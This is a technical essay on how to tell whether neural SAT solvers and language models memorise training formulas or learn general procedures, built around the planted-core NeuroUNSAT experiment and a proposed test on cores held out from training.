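If the formulas come in pairs, a coin flip should decide which formula in each pair is labelled "satisfiable". This keeps the labels balanced and stops the network from predicting them from counts of variables or clauses. Copies that differ only in their variable names have to be removed first, because a graph network must give them the same answer and cannot fit both if their labels differ.

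High accuracy on random labels shows only that the network can store that many formulas. To find out whether it also stored them when trained on the correct labels, the experimenter has to compare accuracy in the two runs. If the 2QBF network also reached 80% on 160 randomly labelled pairs, the correct labels would have been no easier to fit. If it reached only 60%, the correct labels would have been easier to fit because of something the network had learned from them, even though this did not carry over to new formulas.

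The closest published experiment on a satisfiability task appears to be one by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every person either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave), and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. If Bᵢ stands for "person i is a knight" and Sᵢ for that person's statement, a solution is an assignment that satisfies

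$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1) \land (B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2) \land \dots \land (B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

For each training puzzle, they picked a random number of people, at least one, and swapped those people's identities in the answer, so every training answer was wrong. Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, still got better at new puzzles after training on these wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did not improve when all the answers to five-person puzzles were wrong, but it did when at most half were.

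Xie and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the identities that were still correct. The labels are indeed not random. In a five-person puzzle the procedure swaps three identities on average, so each one is correct with probability 40%, compared with 50% for random labels, and labels that are wrong more often than right are also informative. A cleaner probe would choose each person's identity by a coin flip.

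A network can also both memorise examples and learn a general procedure. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels. The models memorised the wrong labels but still answered clean new problems correctly. The parts of the network involved in generalising appeared to be a subset of those involved in recalling the wrong labels. A network that fits random labels well may therefore still have learned a general procedure from correct ones.

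### Altering formulas from the training set

Another approach is to change a training formula slightly and check whether the network's answer changes only when it should. Renaming the variables, for example, doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfiable, but a network that has stored the formula as a string will no longer match it to the stored answer.

This test is uninformative for NeuroSAT because the network's built-in symmetries guarantee a pass. In *MILP-SAT-GNN*, Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025) prove that renaming variables also cannot change the output of their own graph network, which has one node per variable and marks negation by the sign of the edge. That design does not guarantee the same output when variables are swapped with their negations. Swapping both variables in (x ∨ y) this way changes the signs of the edges and the number attached to the clause node, so the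 output can change. Of these two tests, only swapping signs is informative for this network.

For a transformer, both tests are informative, but a failure has two possible causes. The network may have stored the original string, or it may handle some variable names worse than others. Renaming the variables in new formulas as well helps distinguish these causes. Suppose a transformer scores 99% on training formulas and 80% on new ones. If renaming lowers the training score to 80% and leaves the new-formula score unchanged, the original gap came from stored formulas. If both scores fall to 60%, the transformer also depends on the names.

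Flipping a literal tests graph networks too, because it changes the graph. The difficulty is that the label often stays the same. Take the four-clause formula from earlier, whose only solution is x false, y true, z true:

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

A satisfiable formula with eight literals can stay satisfiable whichever one is flipped. The experimenter therefore has to run a solver after each flip, or use SR pairs, which come with a flip known to change the label. For this test it makes sense to break the rule about keeping pairs together and test on the partners of the training formulas. A network that recalls the label of the most similar training formula will get these wrong.

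The test also needs edits that keep the label, to catch a network that gives every near-copy the opposite answer. Geisler and colleagues list edits that are known to keep the label without running a solver. In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, one may add or remove any literals as long as each clause keeps a literal that the solution makes true. In the formula above, one can remove x from the first clause but not y. In an unsatisfiable formula, one may delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, or change clauses freely as long as some unsat core stays intact.

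They then used gradient descent to search for safe edits that would make NeuroSAT fail. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 50.0%, while random edits of the same size lowered it only to 86.4%. On satisfiable formulas, well-chosen changes to 0.2% of the literals (one or two at this size) lowered accuracy to below 50%.

This fragility cannot come from storage, because NeuroSAT was just as accurate on new formulas as on its training set. It must come from whatever the network applies to both. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the cause is features peculiar to the generator or an architecture that is not expressive enough. Removing true literals may also contribute by leaving a formula with fewer solutions, which would make it harder for any method that searches for one in a limited number of rounds. However, Geisler and colleagues report that the difficulty is specific to the network under attack.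 A better test for storage is to apply random edits to both training and new formulas and look for a larger drop in accuracy on the training formulas.

### A memorisation score for language models

Xie and colleagues turned the idea of altered puzzles into a number. Their score, LiMem, is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not consistently after small changes:

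$$\mathrm{LiMem} = \mathrm{Acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{CR}) = \frac{\#\text{correct} - \#\text{consistently correct}}{\#\text{total}}$$

CR is the consistency ratio, the share of solved puzzles that stay solved after the changes. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles and still solves 400 of those 900 after the changes. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.44 and its score is 0.5. A model that solved 900 and kept 880 would score 0.02, but a model that solved only 25 and kept 5 would get the same score, so a low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high.

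Some changes replaced all or part of a statement so that the puzzle had a different solution. Others changed only the wording, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements. Models trained on 1,000 eight-person puzzles scored about 0.5 on those puzzles. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, as expected if the models had stored individual puzzles, and higher for changed statements than for changed wording.

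The highest score, about 0.8 for Llama3-8B, is weaker evidence of memorisation. It came from puzzles that redefined knights as liars, where the models got almost nothing right. Xie and colleagues think the models may have still assumed that knights are truthful. That mistake would raise the score even if the models had not stored any of the puzzles.

The score can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a model solves 300 of 1,000 puzzles early in training and still solves 120 of those after they are changed, it fails on 60% of the changed puzzles and scores 0.18. If it later solves 900 and still solves 450 of those after the changes, it fails on only 50% but scores 0.45. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern as training went on, and accuracy on new puzzles also improved. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved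 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before.

The score needs several altered versions of each formula when the only possible answers are satisfiable and unsatisfiable. A guess is rarely right on an eight-person puzzle, which has 256 possible answers, but it is right half the time when there are only two. A network that has stored every training formula and guesses on altered ones would therefore score only 0.5 with one alteration per formula. With six, it would pass them all for about one formula in 64 and score 0.98.

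Later studies have applied similar tests to famous puzzles, which language models have probably met many times in training. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) used 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals and significantly worse than people on the altered ones. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed famous puzzles slightly to make them trivial, and even models that reason at length before answering gave the old solution about a fifth of the time. As a control, the study also put the same trivial puzzles in different settings. All the models did better on these, so they were capable of the logic and the familiar wording had misled them.

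The effect persists in newer models, though it need not involve any particular stored puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that sound like riddles but have a plain literal answer. The models looked for a trick in 49.7% of these trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models on positions of varying familiarity, and every model played worse on the kinds of positions its training was less likely to have covered. None of these studies could check the training data directly. A neural SAT solver's training set is known exactly, so the same tests give much clearer answers for SAT solvers.

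### What a graph network cannot store

A graph network can store an answer only for something that it can tell apart from other inputs, and the WL test marks the limit. The colouring starts with one colour for all literals and another for all clauses, and each round updates it by this rule:

$$\chi^{t+1}(v) = \big(\chi^{t}(v),\ \{\!\{\chi^{t}(w) : w \in N_1(v)\}\!\},\ \{\!\{\chi^{t}(w) : w \in N_2(v)\}\!\}\big)$$

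N₁(v) contains v's neighbours along literal-clause edges, and N₂(v) contains those along literal-negation edges. The double braces mean that repeated colours count separately. The procedure stops when a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes. NeuroSAT always gives the same vector to two nodes that end with the same colour.

The earlier pair of three-variable formulas from Peltonen and Wattenhofer shows how this goes wrong. The satisfiable formula uses six two-literal clauses to require x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃. Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false satisfies it. The other formula replaces x₂ ≠ x₃ with x₂ = x₃, which makes it unsatisfiable because x₁ and x₂ must both equal x₃ but differ from each other.

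The first round of colouring splits no group of nodes in either graph, so the procedure stops without distinguishing them. A network like NeuroSAT that trains on only these two formulas will score 50% on them, however large it is and however long it trains. Cardillo and colleagues give a similar pair, in which six variables form either one ring or two rings of three, and neighbouring variables must have different values. Only the single ring is satisfiable, because true and false cannot alternate around a ring of three.

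The WL test cannot tell apart two formulas with the same number of variables if, in both, every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that SAT is still NP-complete for formulas of this kind.

More powerful networks correspond to stronger versions of the test, called k-WL, which colour groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. Peltonen and Wattenhofer's main theorem is that no fixed k is enough to distinguish every satisfiable formula from every unsatisfiable one. For every k, there are two formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that k-WL cannot tell apart. Both have at most three literals per clause, and their numbers of variables and clauses are proportional to k.

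The proof uses two formulas built from a graph. The first is satisfiable exactly when each edge can be given a direction so that every node has an even number of outgoing edges. Each edge leaves exactly one node, so the outgoing edges add up to the number of edges, and the formula is satisfiable only if that number is even. Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that evenness is also sufficient for the graphs they use. The second formula treats one edge as pointing both ways. This changes the total by one, so exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable. The contradiction in the other depends on parity over the whole graph and can't be found in any small part of the formula.

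Low training accuracy might mean that a network failed to store its formulas, or that it could not tell them apart. Running the WL test on the training set beforehand gives the highest accuracy that any network with these limits could reach.

The WL limit is rarely a problem for random formulas. Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas, forced all literals of the same colour to have the same truth value, and checked whether a solution remained. If none remains, no network within the WL limit can output a satisfying assignment. Three or four rounds of colouring were usually enough for random formulas, and in about 40% of them every literal ended up with its own colour. Among 448 formulas from the international SAT competitions, only 234 kept a solution.

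### Random numbers as name tags

Giving every node a random starting number avoids the WL limit, because two nodes that would otherwise look identical almost certainly differ. Cardillo and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of formulas and any error rate above zero, some graph network with these random features misclassifies each formula with a probability below that rate. They prove a similar result without random features for sets in which the WL test gives every variable and clause of a formula its own colour.

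These results are about fitting, so they do not cover formulas outside the set. They rest on more general theorems, and the one for random features shows what kind of fitting is involved. In *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) prove that a network with random features can approximate any function of graphs up to a fixed size, provided that the function does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Assigning random labels to formulas of different structure defines such a function. In their proof, they use the random numbers to identify the nodes, write a logical description of each graph, and join the descriptions of all graphs with the answer "yes" into one long "or", which is a lookup table. A theorem that a network can fit every formula in a dataset is therefore no evidence that it can learn to solve SAT.

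Training may not find such a solution even if one exists. Abboud and colleagues built a dataset called EXP from 600 pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that the WL test cannot tell apart. A plain graph network must therefore score 50% on it. With random features, the same network type averaged between 96.6% and 98.0% on held-out formulas, depending on how the researchers drew the random numbers. The network with random features needed more than 100 passes over the data, while a network that works on groups of three nodes needed about 10.

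The network had not seen those formulas before, so it cannot have achieved the result by storing answers to individual formulas. But Abboud and colleagues built every EXP pair around two small cores, one satisfiable and one not, and these cores alone determine the labels. A network that had learned to recognise the cores could score just as well without being able to solve any other kind of formula.

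## Planting a fixed contradiction: the NeuroUNSAT experiment

The EXP dataset includes recurring cores for another purpose, and the chance to memorise them is a side effect. In an earlier experiment, Selsam and colleagues deliberately planted recurring cores in formulas, then used those formulas to train NeuroUNSAT, which has the same architecture as NeuroSAT. Selsam's doctoral dissertation, *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem* (2019), describes the same experiment in slightly more detail.

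### How SRC(n, u) makes a pair

The generator, SRC(n, u), is a variant of SR(n). Here n is the number of variables and u is the core to be planted, which uses only the first few of them. It must be possible to make u satisfiable by negating one of its literals, and u′ stands for this repaired version. The generator makes a pair of formulas as follows:

1. Choose a literal in u at random and negate it, which gives u′.
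2. Start a formula with the clauses of u′.
3. Add random clauses over all n variables, drawn as in SR(n), until the formula becomes unsatisfiable.
4. Negate one literal in the last clause. The formula is now satisfiable, for the same reason as in SR(n).
5. Copy this formula and replace u′ with u. The copy is unsatisfiable because it contains u.

The smallest core in the experiment has three clauses, (a) ∧ (b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b). Suppose the generator negates the last literal, so that u′ is (a) ∧ (b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b), and then draws (¬a ∨ c) and (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d). The only satisfying assignment so far makes all four variables true. The next random clause is (¬a ∨ ¬d), which rules that assignment out, so the generator stops and changes the clause to (¬a ∨ d). The finished pair is

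satisfiable: (a) ∧ (b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ d)

unsatisfiable: (a) ∧ (b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ d)

The two formulas still differ in the sign of one literal, but that literal is now in the planted core instead of the last random clause.

The generator discards the unsatisfiable formula that made it stop, whose contradiction involved random clauses and no intact copy of u. SR(n) would have kept that formula as the unsatisfiable member of the pair. NeuroUNSAT therefore never trained on a formula whose only contradiction had arisen by chance. Every unsatisfiable core in its training formulas includes the clause with the changed sign, because the satisfiable partner contains all the other clauses.

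### The three cores

Selsam and colleagues used formulas with 40 variables and picked each formula's u at random from three cores. Two are pigeonhole formulas, and the third is a formula called R.

**PP(2,1)** puts two pigeons into one hole. If a and b mean that the first and the second pigeon are in the hole, the clauses are

(a) ∧ (b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b)

The first two clauses force both variables to be true, and the third forbids that. Negating any of the four literals makes the core satisfiable. For example, changing (a) to (¬a) lets the first pigeon stay outside.

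**PP(3,2)** puts three pigeons, a, b and c, into two holes. The variable a₁ means that pigeon a is in hole 1, and so on, which makes six variables. Three clauses give every pigeon a hole, and six prevent sharing:

(a₁ ∨ a₂) ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂) ∧ (c₁ ∨ c₂)

(¬a₁ ∨ ¬b₁) ∧ (¬a₁ ∨ ¬c₁) ∧ (¬b₁ ∨ ¬c₁)

(¬a₂ ∨ ¬b₂) ∧ (¬a₂ ∨ ¬c₂) ∧ (¬b₂ ∨ ¬c₂)

The nine clauses cannot all be true. If a₁ is true, b₁ and c₁ must be false, so b₂ and c₂ must both be true, which the last clause forbids. If a₁ is false, a₂ must be true, and the same argument works with the holes exchanged. Negating any of the 18 literals makes the core satisfiable. For example, changing (a₁ ∨ a₂) to (¬a₁ ∨ a₂) allows pigeon a to have no hole, and changing (¬a₁ ∨ ¬b₁) to (a₁ ∨ ¬b₁) allows a and b to share hole 1. The original clauses also describe colouring the corners of a triangle with two colours so that no two corners match.

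**R** has eight clauses on four variables:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄)

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄)

Knuth derived the formula from a combinatorial design by Ronald Rivest and uses it in *The Art of Computer Programming* as a small test case for solvers. Trying every combination of values for x₁ and x₂ is enough to refute it. If x₁ and x₂ are both true, the fifth clause forces x₃ to be true and the seventh forces x₄ to be false, which violates the sixth. If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, the fourth clause forces x₄ to be true and the seventh forces x₃ to be false, which violates the second. The two cases with x₁ false also lead to a violated clause.

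Counting assignments gives another proof that R is unsatisfiable and also explains the repairs. Four variables have 16 assignments, and a three-literal clause on them rules out exactly two. No two of R's eight clauses rule out the same assignment, so together they rule out all 16. Negating a literal makes its clause rule out two other assignments, and the two it used to rule out become solutions because no other clause excludes them. Each of the 24 possible single-literal changes therefore repairs R. If the first clause becomes (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), the solutions have x₁ and x₂ false and x₃ true, with x₄ free. *SAT0* (2021), the documentation of a simple solver written in preparation for Knuth's book, gives the same solutions for R when that clause is missing.

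### What the trained network did

NeuroUNSAT's test accuracy of 100% means it learned to handle all three cores. Each core appeared in about a third of the formulas, so a network that handled two and guessed on the third would have scored about 83%.

Selsam and colleagues looked at the votes of individual literals on a pair of 30-variable formulas with PP(3,2) as the core. On the unsatisfiable formula, the votes became strongly negative, which means "unsatisfiable" with high confidence. On the satisfiable partner, the literals of the repaired core also showed activity, but this did not lead to a confident "unsatisfiable" verdict. They interpret this as a comparison with a stored pattern that the repaired core does not quite match.

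They also found that the network's internal vectors reveal where the core is. After the last round, they divided the vectors of all the literals into two clusters. In 98% of test cases, the literals of the core formed their own cluster. The dissertation adds an example with 100 variables and PP(3,2), in which 12 of the 200 literals belong to the core. The vectors of these 12 were easy to separate from the rest, although the network had trained on formulas with only 40 variables.

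This rules out NeuroUNSAT having relied on some statistic of the whole formula, but it doesn't quite show that the clusters mark a contradiction. The repaired core in the satisfiable partner has the same variables in clauses of the same lengths, so its literals are almost as unusual. An experimenter could test this by applying the same clustering to the satisfiable formulas. If the planted literals separated just as well there, the clusters would mark where the generator had planted a core, whether or not it was contradictory.

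### Two explanations for the same score

Selsam and colleagues suspected that NeuroUNSAT was only memorising subgraphs. They wrote that "there is no evidence it has learned a generic procedure to prove unsat", and they did not expect it to work on arbitrary cores.

Memorising the cores would be enough, because a formula in SRC data is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains one of the three. Every unsatisfiable formula contains one by construction, and a satisfiable formula can't contain a contradiction. There are 46 ways to repair a core by changing one sign (4 for PP(2,1), 18 for PP(3,2) and 24 for R), but most of them look the same to a network that is unaffected by renaming variables or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula. All repairs of PP(2,1) have the same structure. Those of PP(3,2) have two structures, depending on whether the changed sign is in a pigeon's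 clause or a hole's. R has at most three, because replacing x₁ by x₂, x₂ by x₃, x₃ by x₄ and x₄ by ¬x₁ gives back the same eight clauses. The network therefore had to distinguish three structures from at most six others, among random clauses that don't affect the answer.

A general refutation procedure would also score 100%, provided that it was strong enough for these cores. They differ in what they require:

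| Core | Variables | Clauses | Literals per clause | A general method that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP(2,1) | 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 | unit propagation |
| PP(3,2) | 6 | 9 | 2 | chains of implications, as in 2-SAT |
| R | 4 | 8 | 3 | guessing and unit propagation |

For PP(3,2), one chain of implications leads from a₁ to its negation and another leads back:

a₁ → ¬b₁ → b₂ → ¬c₂ → c₁ → ¬a₁

¬a₁ → a₂ → ¬b₂ → b₁ → ¬c₁ → c₂ → ¬a₂ → a₁

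A network that had learned only unit propagation would solve the PP(2,1) pairs and guess on the others, scoring about 67%. One that could also follow chains of implications would score about 83%. A perfect score means that the network either has learned a method that also works on R or has stored at least one of the cores. The second case includes mixtures, such as a propagation rule for PP(2,1) and a stored pattern for R.

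The training and test sets contain the same three cores, so test accuracy cannot distinguish between these accounts. Selsam and colleagues report no test on a core that was absent from training, and the dissertation does not add one. They therefore did not establish whether NeuroUNSAT has a general procedure or has only stored patterns, and they were right to qualify their suspicion with "as far as we know". Memorisation is still the more plausible account, because it requires less of the network and nothing in the training data would have favoured a more general method.

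The score is evidence, though, that NeuroUNSAT does not search for a satisfying assignment. On SR(40), NeuroSAT recognised 73% of the satisfiable formulas. Like these, each satisfiable SRC formula would become unsatisfiable if the sign of one literal were flipped, so its solutions should usually not be much easier to find. Yet NeuroUNSAT labelled all the satisfiable SRC formulas correctly. It probably answers "satisfiable" whenever it finds no core, without having found a solution. That default is always right on SRC data but would be wrong for any formula with a different contradiction.

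The experiment is a useful positive control because if the architecture had failed to learn even three fixed contradictions, there would have been little reason to hope that it could learn to refute formulas in general. It shows that a graph network can correctly and confidently classify a formula as unsatisfiable, at least when the contradiction is small and familiar. This result contradicts Yang and colleagues' conjecture about graph networks and unsatisfiability only if what NeuroUNSAT does counts as reasoning.

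### How the planted clauses stand out

As in SR(n), the pairing in SRC(n, u) prevents simple counts from revealing the label, so the baseline classifier recommended earlier would score close to 50% and give no warning of a shortcut. But the network can use the counts to locate the core, and then it needs only the signs of the literals there to predict the label.

One-literal clauses are the most obvious clue. Every random clause has at least two literals, so a one-literal clause can come only from PP(2,1) or its repaired version. Both formulas in such a pair contain exactly two one-literal clauses, (a) and (b) in the example. The label depends on whether a two-literal clause contradicts both of them.

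This is also exactly what unit propagation checks. In NeuroSAT's architecture, the check needs three rounds. In the first, the literals a and b can receive the information that each is alone in a clause and must be true. In the second, this information can pass to ¬a and ¬b along the edges between opposite literals. In the third, it can reach the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b), where both literals are now known to be false. A detector for the stored shape would look at the same three clauses and edges, so on this core, detecting the shape and applying unit propagation are practically the same computation. Success on PP(2,1) therefore doesn't show whether the network has stored a pattern or learned an inference rule.

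PP(3,2) has no one-literal clauses, but its clauses are unusually short. Only 12% of random clauses have two literals. If an SRC formula has about 200 random clauses, like those in SR(40), around 24 of them are this short, and they are spread over 780 possible pairs of variables. Six variables form 15 pairs, so the expected number of random two-literal clauses among them is

$$24\times\frac{15}{780}\approx 0.46$$

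PP(3,2) has nine. Its variables therefore form a dense knot of short clauses that would almost never occur by chance.

R is harder to identify by clause length, since about 35% of random clauses also have three literals. But it can still be identified by its variables, because its eight clauses all use the same four. Among about 70 random three-literal clauses, the expected number that use only four given variables is about 0.03. Detecting that several clauses share the same variables takes the network more rounds than counting the literals in a clause.

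A transformer that reads the formula as text would get two further clues. The core always uses the first few variables (x₁ to x₆ for PP(3,2)), and the generator writes its clauses before the random ones. NeuroSAT's architecture uses neither variable names nor clause order. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a transformer should rename the variables and shuffle the clauses in every formula, or the network may learn to use only the beginning of the text.

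A generator could disguise the short planted clauses by lengthening them. As Knuth points out, (x ∨ y) is equivalent to (x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) for any other variable z. Likewise, (a) is equivalent to (a ∨ z) ∧ (a ∨ ¬z). By choosing a fresh z each time, the generator could match the lengths of the planted clauses to those of the random ones. It would also produce many more versions of each core, so storing them all would take more memory. But the same three underlying contradictions would still appear in training and testing, so removing the clue of clause length would not make the experiment a test of generalisation.

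### Satisfiable lookalikes

The network may not have needed to store the cores exactly. In training, it only had to distinguish each core from versions with one changed sign, and changing a sign also changes the counts of plain and negated occurrences. Other satisfiable formulas resemble the cores much more closely than these versions do.

Replacing (¬a₁ ∨ ¬c₁) and (¬a₂ ∨ ¬c₂) in PP(3,2) with (¬a₁ ∨ ¬c₂) and (¬a₂ ∨ ¬c₁) makes the formula satisfiable, with a₁, b₂ and c₁ true and the other variables false. But every positive literal still occurs in one clause and every negated literal in two, and each clause still pairs two positive literals or two negated ones. The WL test therefore cannot distinguish the new formula from PP(3,2).

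R also has a lookalike. In R, every literal occurs in exactly three clauses and every clause has three literals. Changing (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) to (¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) to (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) preserves these counts, but the new formula is satisfied when all four variables are true. The WL test again cannot distinguish the two formulas.

Given only the core PP(3,2) or R, NeuroUNSAT would therefore have to give the same answer as for the satisfiable lookalike, and one of the two answers would be wrong. In SRC formulas, the random clauses solve this problem by giving each core variable different surroundings, so the literals soon have different vectors and the network can in principle trace which clauses connect them.

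It is unknown how NeuroUNSAT would respond to satisfiable lookalikes of the cores, because no satisfiable training formula contained a planted one. An experimenter could test this by planting lookalikes among random clauses while keeping the whole formula satisfiable. A network that had stored the exact structure of the cores would still predict "satisfiable", as would one with a sound refutation procedure. A network that had learned only the neighbourhood of a typical core variable would predict "unsatisfiable". In that case, even "memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs" would overstate what the network had learned, since it would be relying on a shortcut that happens to coincide with the cores in SRC data.

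### The same architecture with other training data

NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT have the same architecture and the same kind of one-bit label, but they behave in almost opposite ways. NeuroSAT's votes lean weakly towards "unsatisfiable" at first, then suddenly switch to a confident "satisfiable" on many satisfiable formulas. It never becomes confident that a formula is unsatisfiable, however long it runs. NeuroUNSAT is confident when it detects a contradiction. Selsam and colleagues conclude from their inspection that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment, while NeuroUNSAT detects cores. Mojžíšek and colleagues similarly describe their own graph network as an implicit MaxSAT solver, meaning that it tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

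The difference between the generators explains why. Suppose a network labels an SRC pair by satisfying as many clauses as possible. Any solution of the satisfiable formula also satisfies every clause of its partner except the one with the changed sign. The network would therefore have to satisfy all of some 200 clauses in one formula and all but one in the other, then distinguish the two results. Detecting the core requires checking at most nine clauses and always gives the right answer. Training favours whichever method lowers the error most easily, which on SRC data is detecting the core.

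Detecting a few stored cores would achieve almost nothing on SR data. The contradictions in SR formulas arise by chance and usually involve most of the variables, so the same small core hardly ever recurs. Random formulas with three literals per clause are similar. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025), a study of graph networks that guide conventional solvers, extracted cores from solver proofs for such formulas and found that almost all of them contained every variable. The paper describes these cores as useless as a training target, although they were not the smallest possible cores, which would have taken too much computation to find. A planted core that involves between two and six of 40 variables is therefore a very unusual contradiction for a random formula.

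Two other experiments also changed the labels. Selsam and colleagues briefly mention one in which they trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. The network was highly accurate and gave reasonable predictions within a few rounds. It made errors in both directions and, unlike NeuroSAT, showed no sudden switch.

The other, *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019), trained a simplified version to predict which variables belong to an unsat core. The training set had more than 150,000 unsatisfiable formulas, derived from existing benchmark problems and labelled using a conventional solver. The predictions were then used to guide which variables other solvers tried first. With this help, MiniSat solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT competition within the time limit, and Glucose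 and Z3 solved 11% and 6% more.

These gains show that the predictions are useful on realistic problems, which NeuroUNSAT's perfect score does not show. They are not evidence that the network learned a general refutation procedure, because the conventional solver still does all the proving and a rough estimate of which variables matter is enough to speed it up. Selsam also reports a 20% gain for Glucose on a collection of hard scheduling problems, after training that included easier subproblems from the same collection. The time limit was different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but we would expect a larger gain on problems related to the training set if part of what the network learned was specific to that set.

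In the dissertation, Selsam attributes NeuroSAT's ability to solve unfamiliar formulas partly to its architecture and partly to training data on which large classes of undesirable hypotheses cannot achieve a low error. SRC(40, u) with three fixed cores lacks this property, because a network that has memorised the cores makes no errors.

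## Testing with contradictions the network has never seen

NeuroUNSAT's perfect score is ambiguous because its test formulas contained the same three cores as its training formulas. The natural follow-up is to train on some cores and test on others. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so the design below is a proposal.

The simplest version is to train on two of the three cores, test on the third, and repeat this for each core. The experimenter should score satisfiable and unsatisfiable test formulas separately, because two different failures both give 50% overall accuracy, the same as guessing. A network that has stored the two training cores will find neither in the test formulas and will call all of them satisfiable. A network that calls all of them unsatisfiable has probably reacted to the planted clauses without checking whether they contradict each other.

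A network trained on only two cores can easily lower its error by memorising them, so a failure on the third would be unsurprising. A better version of the test trains the network on hundreds of different cores and holds out dozens of others. If the network is able to learn a general method, that should then be an easier way to lower the error than memorising the shapes of hundreds of cores.

### Finding cores that are really new

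A core that looks new may be a training core with a variable negated throughout. For example, unit propagation refutes (a) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b) in two steps. Swapping b with its negation gives (a) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (b), which is PP(2,1), one of NeuroUNSAT's training cores. NeuroSAT's architecture gives the same output before and after such a swap, so testing it on the first core would only repeat the training core. A transformer would receive a different string encoding the same contradiction. The experimenter should therefore reduce every core to a standard form, as with whole formulas, before dividing the cores between training and test.

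One more link makes the core really new:

(a) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬c)

Unit propagation still refutes the chain, however long it is. In NeuroSAT's architecture, each link takes two rounds, one to force the next literal and one to update its negation. Propagation can start from both ends, so a chain of k variables needs k + 1 rounds to reach the contradiction, and 26 rounds are enough for at most 25 variables. A network that has learned unit propagation should fail on chains too long for its number of rounds and succeed on them when given more. Extra rounds would not help a network that had only memorised short chains.

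A simple rule produces many more cores. It divides the literals of a clause in an existing core into two groups and replaces the clause with two new ones, one containing the first group and a new variable z, the other containing the second group and ¬z. Whichever value z takes, one of the new clauses can be satisfied only by its literals from the old clause, so the old clause must still hold and the contradiction remains. For example, starting from (a) ∧ (¬a), splitting (¬a) into (¬a ∨ b) and (¬b) gives the two-variable chain above. Flipping the sign of z in either new clause makes the core satisfiable, as the SRC generator requires.

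Every split adds one variable and one clause, so these cores always have exactly one more clause than variables. PP(3,2) and R do not have this property, so a good test set should also include formulas related to each.

PP(4,3), which puts four pigeons into three holes, is the next pigeonhole problem after PP(3,2). It has 12 variables and 22 clauses. Four clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and six clauses per hole prevent pigeons from sharing it. PP(4,3) does not contain PP(3,2), because removing any clause from a pigeonhole core makes it satisfiable.

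R has closer relatives. There are 272 ways to choose eight three-literal clauses that, like R's, rule out all 16 assignments to four variables without overlap. Many of them differ only in names and signs, and eight structures remain when we count those as one. One of the seven besides R is this core, which we can call Q:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄)

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₄)

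(¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄)

Whatever x₄ is, the second line means "if x₃, then x₁", the third "if x₁, then x₂" and the fourth "if x₂, then x₃". The three variables must therefore be equal, but the first line forbids them from being all false or all true.

Q and R have the same number of variables and clauses, and in both every literal occurs in three clauses. The WL test cannot distinguish them when each stands alone, so a network that had memorised only R would also classify Q correctly when Q is presented alone. Q is a useful test only when it is embedded in random clauses, which give its variables different surroundings.

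### A satisfiable copy of PP(3,2)

New cores test whether a network detects unfamiliar contradictions, and decoys, which are satisfiable formulas that resemble a core, test whether it reports a contradiction where there is none. The decoy for PP(3,2) described earlier is easiest to understand as a drawing.

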